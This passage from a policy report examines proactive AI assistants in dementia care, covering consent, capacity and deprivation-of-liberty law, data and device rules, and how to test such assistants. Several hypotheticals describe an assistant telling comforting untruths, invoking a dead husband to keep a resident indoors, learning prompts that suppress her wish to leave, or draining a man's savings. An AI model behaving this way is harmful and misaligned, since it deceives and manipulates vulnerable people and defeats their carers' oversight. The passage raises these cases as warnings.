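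Protection carries much more weight for the locked door in the storyboard than for a missed shower, because Felix has wandered off before and could be killed in traffic. But Friedman warns that remote technology can amount to restraint, and a bot that locks him in while his wife is out shopping is restraining him. Alerting his wife or a neighbour as soon as he leaves would reduce the danger without trapping him, as long as someone is near enough to reach him in time.

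### May a machine tell a comforting untruth?

A resident asks every evening when her husband, who died six years ago, will be home. Carers have long disagreed about how to answer, and a voice assistant will pick up the question too.

The case for honesty is that she is an adult asking about her own life. A lie treats her as someone to manage, and staff may come to rely on lies because they make the evening easier. If she finds out, or remembers in a clearer moment, she may stop trusting the people she depends on. The case for a comforting untruth, such as "He's at work", is that it lets her finish her supper, while honesty can be cruel when she can't retain the answer. Each time she hears that he is dead, she may grieve as though for the first time, and by the next evening she has forgotten the answer and asks again.

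Many carers look for a reply that is neither, such as "You're thinking about George. How did you two meet?" This responds to the loneliness behind the question without saying anything false, and some residents are glad to talk. Others notice the evasion and ask again, more anxiously. Some carers will then say something untrue as a last resort, ideally something the family and staff have agreed on so that the resident doesn't hear conflicting stories.

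An assistant could be good at parts of this. It can respond to the twentieth repetition in the same tone as the first, at any hour, and give the agreed answer every time. It can seem arbitrary to let a kind carer say that George is at work but forbid an assistant from saying the same thing when nobody else is there.

There are still reasons to treat the machine differently from a carer. A carer can see from her face that the story is frightening her and change course. An assistant that hears only her voice may miss this, and it can't sit with her if the lie goes wrong. She might hear "He'll be home soon" and go out to the bus stop to meet him. The untruth would also come in the same voice as the reminders about her tablets, and she would have no way to tell which statements to trust. And a system that learns from whether she calms down could learn to give calming but untrue answers to many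 other questions, including some that she needs answered honestly.

It would be worse for the assistant to tell her something untrue before she has asked. If it detects her putting on her coat and says, "George wants you to wait here for him", it is using her marriage to keep her indoors.

A machine should therefore not tell comforting lies, but it doesn't have to announce a death. When she asks about George, it could invite her to talk about him or play a message her daughter recorded. If she keeps asking, it should call a person. At three in the morning in a flat with no night staff, that person may be a stranger at a remote support centre, who will have to decide what to tell her.

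## Who can agree to this, and what does the law require?

Somebody has to agree to having an assistant in a resident's home before it can talk to her about her medication or her late husband. Often they do this by signing one form on the day the equipment arrives.

### What one signature covers

Suppose the woman in the quiet kitchen signs such a form in March. It covers motion sensors in her kitchen and hall, and spoken reminders about her tablets. She understands it and wants the help. The sensors stay the same all year, but the assistant draws more and more conclusions from their data.

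| Month | What the assistant infers | Did she agree to this? |
|---|---|---|
| March | Whether she has probably taken her tablets | Yes |
| June | How well she sleeps, from movement in the hall at night | No |
| September | That she may have a bladder problem, from more trips down the hall | No |
| December | That her memory may be getting worse, from less regular days | No, and she may not want to know |

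Nobody installs anything after March, so she isn't given a new consent form. By December she may also be unable to follow an explanation she understood easily in the spring.

Broader wording would not help much. A sentence such as "We may use sensor data to support your wellbeing" would cover all four rows, but she would learn almost nothing from it. The company can't list every inference in advance either, because a learning system may find patterns its designers never looked for.

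### Four ways to keep an agreement up to date

If a carer asked the resident to sign a new consent form every time the assistant's model of her routine changed, she would soon sign without reading. It makes more sense to ask for her consent again when the assistant begins a new kind of inference, sends results to someone new, or gains the power to act. The carer would need to talk to her before the assistant started estimating how good her memory is, but not before it moved a reminder from 8:30 to 8:40.

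A resident can renew her consent only while she has capacity to make the decision. An advance statement can record what she would want after that. The 70-year-old who hoped to put a household bot in her legal paperwork had this in mind. In England, a binding advance decision can only refuse medical treatment, so a written wish about reminders is not binding, though whoever decides for the resident must consider it. Such statements can also become outdated. A woman who welcomed a talking speaker in 2026 may be frightened of voices by 2030, or the product may have become glasses with a camera.

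In England, a proxy who decides on her behalf needs legal authority, either as an attorney she appointed while she had capacity or as a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection, which handles cases about people who lack capacity. A daughter with neither role should have a say but can't consent for her mother, and signing the consent form doesn't change that. A proxy may also have an interest in the outcome. For example, alerts sent to the daughter may save her a drive across town every morning.

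Continuing assent is the willingness a resident shows from day to day, even if she can't legally consent. If she chats to the assistant's speaker, she probably doesn't mind it. If she turns it to face the wall, her carers should treat that as a refusal and find out why. Assent reflects how she feels now, and she can withdraw it without any paperwork. However, it only covers what she notices, so she can't object to an estimate of her memory that she never sees or hears.

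These methods therefore work best together. Her carers can rely on her assent for the prompts, but new inferences and new recipients need a decision from her or, once she lacks capacity, from someone with the authority to make it.

### One decision at a time

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, staff must presume that an adult resident has capacity and give her all practicable help to decide. An unwise choice does not prove that she lacks capacity, and neither does a diagnosis of dementia. She lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her choice. She may be able to decide about spoken reminders but not about sharing data with an insurer.

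If a resident can't decide, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. That includes considering her past and present wishes, her values, and the views of people who care for her. They must also consider whether something less restrictive of her rights and freedom would achieve the same purpose.

If the purpose is to help her take her tablets, a pill box with an alarm or a reminder at a fixed time might be enough, and neither requires a record of her movements. The trials described earlier provide no direct evidence that learned timing works better, so a provider would need a reason specific to her to start with learned prompts, such as mornings so irregular that a fixed alarm usually sounds at the wrong time. The Act doesn't oblige the provider to choose the least restrictive option in every case, but a provider that never considered a simple alarm would struggle to defend its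 decision.

### What England's care regulator expects

In *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, dated 21 May 2026, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) states that it applies the regulations that already cover care providers, including those on person-centred care, dignity, consent, safety and governance. It does not assess or approve particular products.

It expects providers using AI to keep monitoring and evaluating its outputs, give people enough information to make decisions about their care, and offer a non-digital route where needed. It also expects a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's privacy and rights. AI may support human decisions but not replace them.

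The CQC lists the risk that people who don't understand AI may refuse care. Residents who depend on their carers may be more likely to accept an assistant they don't understand than to refuse it. They may feel that refusing is rude, or think the assistant comes with the room.

The principles are sensible but general. They don't limit unneeded prompts, and they have no rule for when a new inference requires a new conversation. The regulator published draft assessment frameworks in March 2026 and may add guidance on AI. Its powers apply to care providers, so they might not cover a companion robot that a son buys for his mother's flat.

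### The end of the "acid test"

Under the Mental Capacity Act, the person who decides what is best for a resident often also runs her care. Until June 2026, many residents had an independent check as well, because the law counted them as deprived of their liberty.

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids depriving anyone of liberty without a lawful procedure and access to a court. In the 2014 case *Cheshire West*, the UK Supreme Court adopted an "acid test" for people who lacked capacity to decide about their living arrangements. They were deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seemed happy.

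In care homes and hospitals, meeting this test triggered the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. These gave the person two independent assessors, a representative and a route to the Court of Protection (Walker, 2026, *Rule of law*). England had 13,000 cases in the year before the test and ten times as many in the year after. By 2024–25 there were 364,900 applications.

On 2 June 2026, seven justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), assessors deciding whether someone is deprived of their liberty must now weigh the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff apply them. They also consider whether the person objects, how normal the setting is, and what the restrictions are for. No single factor is decisive, so supervision and freedom to leave still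 count but no longer settle the question by themselves.

The court also widened the meaning of valid consent to confinement. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, explain that the standard is lower than the one for capacity. A person can meet it if they have a basic understanding of their living circumstances and show that they accept them. Someone in a secure care home may consent tacitly if they understand their situation and don't object when they have a realistic opportunity to do so. Where there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

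The court's reasoning is somewhat persuasive. Under the old approach, a woman who said every day that she loved her home could still need formal assessments, because the law gave her opinion no weight on this point. The justices thought ignoring such views was arbitrary and could lead to needless intrusion into people's lives.

The charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, which intervened in the case, fear that people will lose independent checks because they are quiet. In a joint statement in Mind's *'The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation'*, they warn that the law may treat passivity as consent, even when the person has never known a less restricted life. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told Walker that people may also seem to agree because they are under pressure, or because they depend on a carer and are afraid to say what they want.

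Official guidance addresses part of this concern. In *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026, updated September), England's Department of Health and Social Care tells staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent. It says sedation, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and not wanting to be a burden can stop people expressing their wishes. It also says staff who are unsure whether someone objects should refer the case to the local authority or the court.

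Later cases show how hard it is to tell whether a resident is deprived of their liberty. *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a case in which a very experienced assessor could not engage with a care-home resident known as TW and concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. But a social worker gave evidence that TW had repeatedly objected to living there, though she mainly raised this with people from outside the home and not with the staff she saw every day. An assistant's log of her daily routine could easily have missed those objections too.

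People who no longer count as deprived of liberty keep other protections. In a case about twin sisters, reported in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026), the judge pointed to the Care Act 2014, which requires councils to review care plans, investigate suspected abuse and provide an advocate for some people. He rejected the argument that the right to private life also requires a check by someone independent of the state. However, the council that reviews a care plan may also have arranged the care, so the charities' worry about independence seems justified. The rule on serious doubt does make it less likely that silence alone will count as consent.

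The judgment is relevant to assistants because the justices included electronic monitoring among measures that carers may use in someone's interests but that are open to overuse or abuse, according to the extracts in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*. The judgment's new meaning of valid consent applies only to confinement, and the CQC (2026) states that it does not apply to consent to care and treatment. A resident may therefore be happy in her care home without having agreed to an assistant that studies her sleep.

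### What if prompts produced the contentment?

None of the judgments described here involved a proactive assistant, so this is an argument from them and not settled law.

Suppose a care-home resident goes to the locked front door at about four o'clock on 20 of 30 afternoons. The assistant learns that she usually stays in her chair if it suggests looking at her photograph album at ten to four. Two months later, she goes to the door on 2 of 30 afternoons. An assessor visits, finds her smiling over the album and reads a log with almost no attempts to leave.

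The log would look the same under three different explanations. She may be genuinely content, perhaps because she was bored and the album is what she wanted. She may still want to go out but be too distracted to act on it. Or she may have learned that trying the door doesn't get her out.

The nearest comparison in the judgment is medication. Kelly and colleagues note that sedatives are relevant if they can suppress a person's objections. In November, a judge considered this point in the case of a 17-year-old girl with a severe learning disability who needed a caesarean section. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) reports that the judge distinguished sedation to keep the girl calm in an unfamiliar hospital from sedation to overcome a strong objection to the operation. The judge also declined to treat the girl's lack of objection as a preference,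 because the girl understood very little of what the operation involved.

By the same reasoning, showing a resident an album to relieve boredom resembles ordinary good care, but choosing prompts because they stop her trying to leave comes closer to suppressing an objection. If the prompt is false, such as a message that her dead husband wants her to wait, her apparent acceptance should count for very little.

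A resident's contentment is not automatically worthless because something or someone shaped it. Treating it that way could cast suspicion on every pleasant care home. Carers have always used tea, music and conversation to cheer people up, and nobody thinks a resident's happiness is invalid because a kind carer caused it. Unlike a sedated person, the resident can also ignore the album and walk to the door. The important question is whether she could still object, and whether anyone would notice if she did.

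An assessor could investigate this by reading the records from before the prompts began and asking staff to pause the prompts for a few afternoons, with a carer ready to sit with her or take her for a walk. If she goes to the door on four of five afternoons without the prompt, she probably still wants to go out, and her calm with the prompt is weak evidence of consent. If she stays in her chair and asks for the album, the evidence is stronger.

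If the answer remains unclear, the rule on serious doubt should apply and nobody should infer consent. Even then, the assessor must weigh everything else before concluding that she is deprived of her liberty. In a case reported in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026), the judge similarly accepted that genuine contentment can count as consent but warned that mere acquiescence may not.

### American rules on rights and cameras

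In the United States, the strongest protection for many residents comes from a condition of funding. Medicaid's home and community-based services rule, which dates from 2014, gives people in provider-run homes specific rights, such as a lockable door, control over their own schedule, visitors, and access to food at any time. A provider can modify these rights only for an individual, and only if it meets certain conditions. The State of Alabama sets them out for its providers:

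- The person has a specific assessed need that explains why the modification is necessary.
- The care plan documents the positive support the provider used before the modification.
- It also documents less intrusive methods that did not work.
- The provider regularly collects and reviews data on whether the modification works.
- It sets time limits for reviewing whether the modification is still necessary.
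- It gives an assurance that the modification will cause no harm.
- The person gives informed consent before it begins.

Suppose a group home wants to stop a man with diabetes eating at night. If staff lock the fridge, they are clearly restricting his access to food and must meet every condition in the rule. If an assistant learns when he gets hungry and says, "The kitchen's closed until breakfast", that may stop him just as reliably. But staff may not think of a spoken message as a modification, and so may not document it or ask for his consent. The sensible reading of the rule is that a prompt meant to stop him using a right needs the same safeguards as a locked fridge.

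The rule covers home and community services funded by Medicaid, not nursing homes or care that people buy with their own money. States add their own requirements. Nebraska DHHS's *Cameras in HCBS Settings* (2025) allows cameras for remote support only if the participant chooses to have them, and participants can change their minds at any time. If a participant cannot consent, the provider may not use cameras for this purpose. The document also bans video cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, and prohibits providers from using cameras for staff convenience or to replace staff.

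This is stricter than England's approach, where someone else can approve a device in a person's best interests. The stricter rule protects people who can't object, but it could also deny them useful help. A camera-based handwashing system like COACH would not be allowed in a Nebraska participant's bathroom, even if it let her wash without a stranger in the room.

Nebraska DHHS requires a consent form that states where the cameras are, why they are there, who can access the recordings, when the provider may release them and how long it keeps them. These points are worth covering for any assistant, but the form doesn't have to state what software may infer from the recordings, and the camera rules don't cover motion sensors. A provider could follow the rules exactly and still use a resident's movements in the hall to estimate how good her memory is.

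### What the EU bans, and what it postpones

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

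The words "or the effect" matter for assistants that learn. If an assistant learned that a man with dementia agrees to purchases when he is tired, and drained his savings by suggesting purchases every evening, the company could not defend itself by saying that nobody had planned it. But the threshold for significant harm is high. An assistant that nags a resident 20 times a day would probably not reach it unless she became seriously distressed or stopped taking her medicine.

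The Act places further duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A simple reminder system would not usually qualify. It would be more likely to qualify if a public authority used it to decide how much care someone receives, if it inferred emotions from biometric data such as voice, or if it were a medical device that needs independent assessment.

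Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a care home buying an assistant in late 2026 can't yet rely on the high-risk duties, although the ban already protects its residents.

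### Health data and the tap on "Agree"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. Data from a motion sensor in a hall may therefore count as health data once software uses them to infer a bladder problem.

An organisation needs a specific legal ground to use such data. Explicit consent is one, and the provision of health or social care under professional confidentiality is another, so a care home may not need a resident's consent for every record. It must still tell her how it uses her data, collect no more than it needs, and use the data only for purposes compatible with those it was collected for.

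Building a model of a resident's routine is also profiling, which the GDPR defines as automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health or behaviour. The law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic cut in care hours would count, though a reminder to drink water is unlikely to. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score. An assistant's estimate of a resident's decline could fall under this rule if a funder treated it as decisive.

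A recent English case concerned what counts as consent under the UK's version of the GDPR. A man with a gambling problem had accepted a company's cookies and other uses of his data. UK Human Rights Blog (2026) reports that the High Court found his consent "insufficiently freely given" because of his vulnerability. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it held that the test is objective, so a clear affirmative act by someone with capacity can be valid consent whatever they privately felt. Solicitors Journal's *RTM v Bonne Terre* reports that the case went back to the High Court, with his claim that the company treated him unfairly still unresolved.

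This means that if a resident with capacity taps "Agree" because she doesn't want to annoy her carer, her consent may still be valid. The ruling concerns people who can decide for themselves, so a resident without capacity is in a different position. The fairness requirement may protect dependent residents better than consent does, because it also covers how an organisation uses their data after they have agreed.

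### When is a prompting system a medical device?

Whether a proactive assistant is a medical device depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. In the EU, software is a medical device if it is intended for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease, or alleviating or compensating for a disability. The UK definition is similar, and the CQC directs providers to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates software and AI used as medical devices.

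A speaker that announces "It's nine o'clock, time for your tablets" at a time set by a carer would usually fall outside the definition of a medical device. Software that advises a resident to skip a dose because she seems dizzy would almost certainly fall within it, as would software sold to detect worsening dementia. A reminder learned from a resident's behaviour lies in between. It may avoid regulation as a device if the company sells it as a household convenience, but if the company promises that it will compensate for memory loss caused by dementia, it is much harder to argue that its purpose isn't medical.

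American regulation also depends on intended use. The Food and Drug Administration generally does not enforce device rules for low-risk software that helps people manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment. Many reminder products can therefore reach American homes without official review of how often their prompts are wrong.

If the assistant were regulated as a medical device, its manufacturer would have to provide evidence of safety and report serious incidents. Meeting these requirements would not establish whether a resident had agreed to use the assistant, or whether she wanted prompts at a particular time, such as during breakfast.

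### What each set of rules would catch

The table applies these rules to the problems described earlier. Its judgements are inferred from the rules, because few courts or regulators have dealt with assistants of this kind.

| Rules | Would probably catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mental Capacity Act | An assistant installed for someone who can't decide, when nobody has considered a simple alarm | New inferences, if nobody reviews the original decision |
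| CQC regulations | A care provider that never checks its assistant's output | A device that relatives buy and run themselves |
| Article 5 after the 2026 judgment | Prompts that form part of close control over a resident who objects | A resident who has stopped objecting because of the prompts |
| Medicaid home and community-based rule | A locked fridge without a documented need and consent | A message that has the same effect as the lock |
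| Nebraska's camera rules | A camera in a bedroom, or remote support by camera for someone who can't consent | A memory estimate based on motion sensors |
| EU AI Act's ban | An assistant that exploits a man's dementia and empties his savings | Frequent unneeded prompts that cause only irritation |
| Data protection law | Secret reuse of health data to cut someone's care | In the UK, agreement from a resident with capacity who felt unable to refuse |
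| Medical device law | Advice about doses from software with no evidence of safety | A wrong reminder from a product sold as a household convenience |

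## What tests would reveal these problems?

The law leaves most of the testing to manufacturers and care providers. The CQC, for example, expects providers to monitor an AI system's outputs but sets no test for a proactive assistant to pass. A sensible evaluation begins where mistakes can't hurt anyone, then exposes residents to the assistant gradually.

| Stage | What reaches the resident | What it can reveal | What it misses |
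|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded days | Nothing | Unneeded, repeated and badly timed prompts | Her reactions |
| Simulated residents | Nothing | Poor responses to refusals and rare events | How real residents behave |
| Silent running | Sensors, but no prompts | False claims and unneeded prompts in her own home | Annoyance, distress and dependence |
| Small supervised trial | Prompts, with a carer nearby | Effects on completed tasks and distress | Rare harms and slow changes |
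| Sampling after launch | Prompts in daily life | Rare errors, dependence and learned pressure | Harm that nobody records |

A failure at any stage should send the assistant back for repair. A pass justifies only the next stage.

### Replaying recorded days

In a replay, the assistant works through old sensor records in time order and decides at each point whether it would speak. It must use only the records available up to that point. In the tests by Li and colleagues, each system started with an empty memory for every home and had to commit to a decision before it could store the current record. If a need lasted through several records, a prompt counted as correct only at the first reliable opportunity, unless something changed later.

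In most of the test cases, the assistant should stay silent. Zeng and colleagues made 150 such cases by deleting the memory that justified a reminder. A provider could adapt this by taking a morning when a reminder about tablets was right and adding a nurse's note that the resident had them at 7:30. A good assistant would give the reminder in the original case and stay silent in the altered one. Other versions could include a flat sensor battery, a visiting sister or a cancelled day-centre session.

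The test records should come from the kind of home where the assistant will work. Li and colleagues found that ProactMem's intrusion rate was 10.3% on records from the homes and 46.1% on records from an exercise study. For Mem0, the general-purpose memory system, the rates were 7.3% and 81.0%. A provider who saw only the home results might think Mem0 was just as cautious in other settings.

A replay can't show how a prompt would have changed the rest of the day, or whether the resident would have ignored it, resented it or benefited from it.

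### Why simulated residents are weak stand-ins

A language model can simulate a resident who responds to an assistant's prompts. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to simulate people with early, middle or late Alzheimer's disease during tasks such as taking medicine. Fourteen dementia-care experts rated 112 of the simulated responses, giving average realism scores of about 3.5 to 4 out of 5. They also commented on 20 responses. Nine comments were about mistakes in the task, such as planning several steps ahead when the person probably couldn't. Five were about the simulated person being too compliant, and four were about behaviour that didn't fit the setting. One expert pointed out that assisted-living staff may store medicines centrally, not in the resident's room.

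Excessive compliance by simulated residents is a serious flaw in a test for nagging, because an assistant that nags will look successful if the resident always gives in. Simulated users are also too compliant outside dementia care. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users cooperated too readily, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected to the AI agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

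The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were least adequate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested three sets of quality checks for simulators, and none detected a simulated user that was biased towards one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' ranking.

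Better design can make simulated patients more realistic. According to *DemMA* (2026), most have stable cognition and show too little repetition, contradiction and confusion about time, so its own simulator models these symptoms. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior doctors reviewed 32 simulated consultations and judged that the patient stayed in character in 87.5% of them. Some of the characters were disoriented or gave poor medical histories. But a plausible consultation doesn't show how a real resident would react to repeated reminders in one day.

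Simulated residents are therefore more useful for finding faults in an assistant than for showing that it is safe. A developer can have a simulated resident refuse a shower 40 times, tap "Done" without doing the task, or ask for her dead husband at three in the morning, without upsetting a real resident.

### Safety tests for vulnerable people

General safety tests often miss messages that are harmless to most people but dangerous to a particular resident. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for risks to older people. It drew on 1,000 posts from an online elder-care forum, 25 reports of AI incidents and six earlier studies to identify 50 types of risk, including scams, unsafe medication advice and undue influence over a will. Ten models answered 500 risky requests, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the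 risk to an older person and avoid enabling it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 89.8% of the time, GPT-5.1 56.2% and GPT-4.1 mini 22.6%. These are 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The more lasting result is that most models labelled at least 60% of the requests unsafe when asked directly, yet many still gave unsafe answers. A provider should therefore test what an assistant does rather than whether it can identify a risk when asked.

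The test covers answers to requests, so it doesn't measure whether an assistant should have spoken at all. It can also fail a sensible answer, such as "Please wait for Anna to change the bulb", which would meet only one of the two criteria because it avoids the danger but doesn't explain it. For someone with dementia, that answer may be better than a warning about falls.

People who rate an assistant's messages also need to know who will hear them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate three leading models' answers to questions about health and money. Without information about the user, the judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7, or "safe". When told that the user was highly vulnerable, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". A gap remained even when the question included up to five facts about the user.

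Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate the judge against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. It still seems right that anyone rating the prompts a resident receives should have her care plan open, because "How about a walk?" looks harmless unless the rater knows that she fell on Tuesday.

### Silent running

In silent running, the assistant receives live data from the resident's home and logs the prompts it would have given, but doesn't deliver them. Hospitals test AI tools in a similar way, which McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call a silent trial in *Artificial intelligence in context*. They describe the lack of evidence from the places that will use a tool as a major gap. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for conducting them. According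 to mivision, an Australian eye-care magazine, McCradden is now leading a project to write some.

During silent running, the assistant logs its prompts without delivering them, so they don't affect the resident's behaviour. If it logs a reminder at 8:30 and she takes her tablets unaided at 8:40, the reminder was probably unnecessary. A month of silent running also records what she does without prompts, which is essential for detecting prompt dependence later.

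Carers need to check prompts on the day they are logged, because they are unlikely to remember three weeks later whether a pill box was empty. If the assistant logs five prompts a day in each of 12 flats, it will log 1,800 in 30 days. Carers could check 300 of these by picking ten at random each day across the scheme.

The resident's usual reminders must continue throughout the test. Staff also need a rule that someone checks at once if a logged prompt suggests immediate danger, such as a stove left on, even if checking spoils the data.

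### Giving and withholding prompts at random

The next stage is a small supervised trial with real prompts. In a micro-randomised trial, software randomly gives or withholds a prompt at each decision point where either choice is acceptable. One person may face hundreds of these random choices. Good days, bad weather and minor illnesses should be about equally common with and without a prompt, so the difference in what people do next is evidence of the prompts' effect.

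*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method through HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app for inactive adults. Each of the 37 participants picked five times of day when they might be able to move more. At each time, the app had a 30% chance of suggesting a short walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a brief movement such as stretching, and a 40% chance of sending nothing. It never sent a suggestion if the person seemed to be driving or was already walking, and people could turn suggestions off for up to eight hours. A wristband counted their steps in the 30 minutes after each of these times.

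Over the six weeks, a suggestion increased steps in that half-hour by an average of about 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1% decrease to a 31% increase. The estimated increase fell from 66% on the first day to 16% by the middle of the trial. Qian and colleagues had expected that people might get used to the suggestions or find them a burden. If the decline followed the straight line they fitted, the effect would have disappeared after about four weeks, so a two-week trial of the same app could have been badly misleading about its longer-term effect.

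Other trials found similar patterns. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* found that 93 students initially walked 729 more steps on days with a message, but the effect shrank over time. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) analysed more than 70,000 random choices about texting 108 people recovering from heart problems. In the first month, texts increased steps over the next hour by 17% among Fitbit users and 10% among Apple Watch users, though the Apple Watch result could have been due to chance. No feature of the texts or the participants consistently predicted who would respond, so even a large trial may not show whom to prompt.

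The HeartSteps designers wanted people to see two suggestions a day, but a pilot showed that about one a day went unseen because phones were in bags or coat pockets, so they raised the average number sent to three a day. In a trial with residents, a care provider should record whether the resident was in the room and had her hearing aids in for each prompt, because a prompt she didn't hear is little evidence about the ones she does.

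The result also depends on how long the test allows for a response. Yu and Qian (2024) reanalysed the step counts minute by minute in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*. People began to respond about ten minutes after a suggestion, and the effect tapered off at around 40 minutes. A five-minute window would have missed the effect, while a window of several hours would have included many unrelated steps. A resident with dementia may need longer to start, so the silent stage is a good time to measure how long she usually takes.

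### What 12 residents can show

Suppose 12 residents take part for 30 days, with four low-risk decision points a day, such as suggestions to water the plants or write a postcard. This makes 1,440 decision points. The assistant withholds 30% of the prompts, so it gives 1,008 and withholds 432. If residents complete about half of the tasks, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,008 + 0.5 × 0.5/432) = 0.056

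or about 6 percentage points either way. If residents complete 56% of tasks with a prompt and 46% without one, the prompts probably raise completion by between 4 and 16 points.

That margin is too narrow because the calculation treats 1,440 decisions by 12 people as independent. Some residents may respond much better than others. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across residents, the margin for residents in general grows to about 9 points. Qian and colleagues recommend statistical corrections for trials with fewer than 50 people.

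For each resident, the assistant gives 84 prompts and withholds 36, so the margin of error for one person is about 20 points. Harm to an individual can easily stay hidden. Suppose prompts raise completion by 10 points for 11 residents but lower it by 20 points for the twelfth, who becomes flustered. Completion still improves by 7.5 points on average, and her result would be statistically significant only about half the time. Reducing her margin of error to 10 points would take almost four months.

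The provider should still look at each resident's results, including how often they heard prompts, completed tasks and became upset. With 12 residents, though, there is about a one in four chance that at least one result will look significantly harmful through luck alone. A bad result should therefore lead to a pause and a closer look at that resident, rather than just being averaged with the others.

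Missing data make individual results even harder to obtain. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used records from ten people in HeartSteps II, a year-long trial, and required each person to have less than 40% missing data on key measures. A similar rule in a care home could exclude residents who take off their wristbands because they dislike them.

### Testing one resident at a time

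Single-case designs, which follow one person closely through planned periods with and without prompts, could reveal some of these problems. The COACH handwashing trial used this approach.

A provider could strengthen the design by choosing the order at random. Over eight weeks, a resident might receive suggestions about her plants in four randomly chosen weeks and none in the others. There are 70 ways to choose those four weeks, so if the suggestions had no effect, the chance that her four best weeks would be the four with suggestions is 1 in 70, or 1.4%.

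Withholding prompts for whole weeks can also reveal effects that withholding single prompts misses. Qian and colleagues stress that a micro-randomised trial measures the effect of adding one prompt to the usual schedule. A resident who hears most of her prompts may manage an occasional morning without them from habit, then struggle when they stop for a week.

Switching prompts on and off is a poor way to test whether they taught a lasting skill. If a man learns to lock his front door, he won't forget how when the prompts stop. His carer could instead start the prompts for each task at a different time, perhaps the door in week three, his laundry in week five and his packed lunch in week seven. If each task improves only after its own prompts start, the prompts are a likely cause.

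These designs take weeks, reliably detect only large effects, and can give misleading results if a resident becomes ill or her dementia progresses. A good result for one resident also doesn't show that the same prompts suit another.

### Prompts the trial must never withhold

A prompt should stay out of the random draw if missing it once could cause serious harm before anyone noticed. This excludes reminders about epilepsy tablets, insulin, or food for someone who takes insulin, and warnings about a hot stove or an open front door at night. The list depends on the person. Missing one suggestion to have a drink is harmless for most residents, but not for a man who has twice been in hospital with dehydration. A resident may also ask to exclude a reminder she never wants to miss, such as one for her sister's birthday.

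Carers can test these prompts without withholding them. Once a week, a carer could give the resident her tablets by hand, leave the cupboard closed and check that the reminder still sounds. The carer should warn the resident first, or run the test while the resident is out.

The assistant can also compare two safe versions of an essential prompt, such as one in a standard voice and one recorded by the resident's daughter. In a crossover trial, each person tries both versions in turn. Stanford (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial of AI-written exercise messages in its My Heart Counts app. A care home could use the same design to compare learned and fixed times for a medicine reminder, as long as both fall within the safe period for taking the medicine.

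### One test for each problem

The limits in this table are suggestions. A provider should set its own before the trial begins, because people who have already put work into a trial can easily find reasons to continue it.

| Problem | Test | Measure | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A carer who knows the resident goes through a random sample of prompts with her | Unneeded prompts per day, estimated from the sample | Switch off learned prompts if the average exceeds two a day for a week |
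| Misleading prompts | Carers promptly check 300 random prompts against the pill box, the fridge or what they saw | Share of prompts that create a false belief | Halt that type of prompt after one false message about medicine, food or danger |
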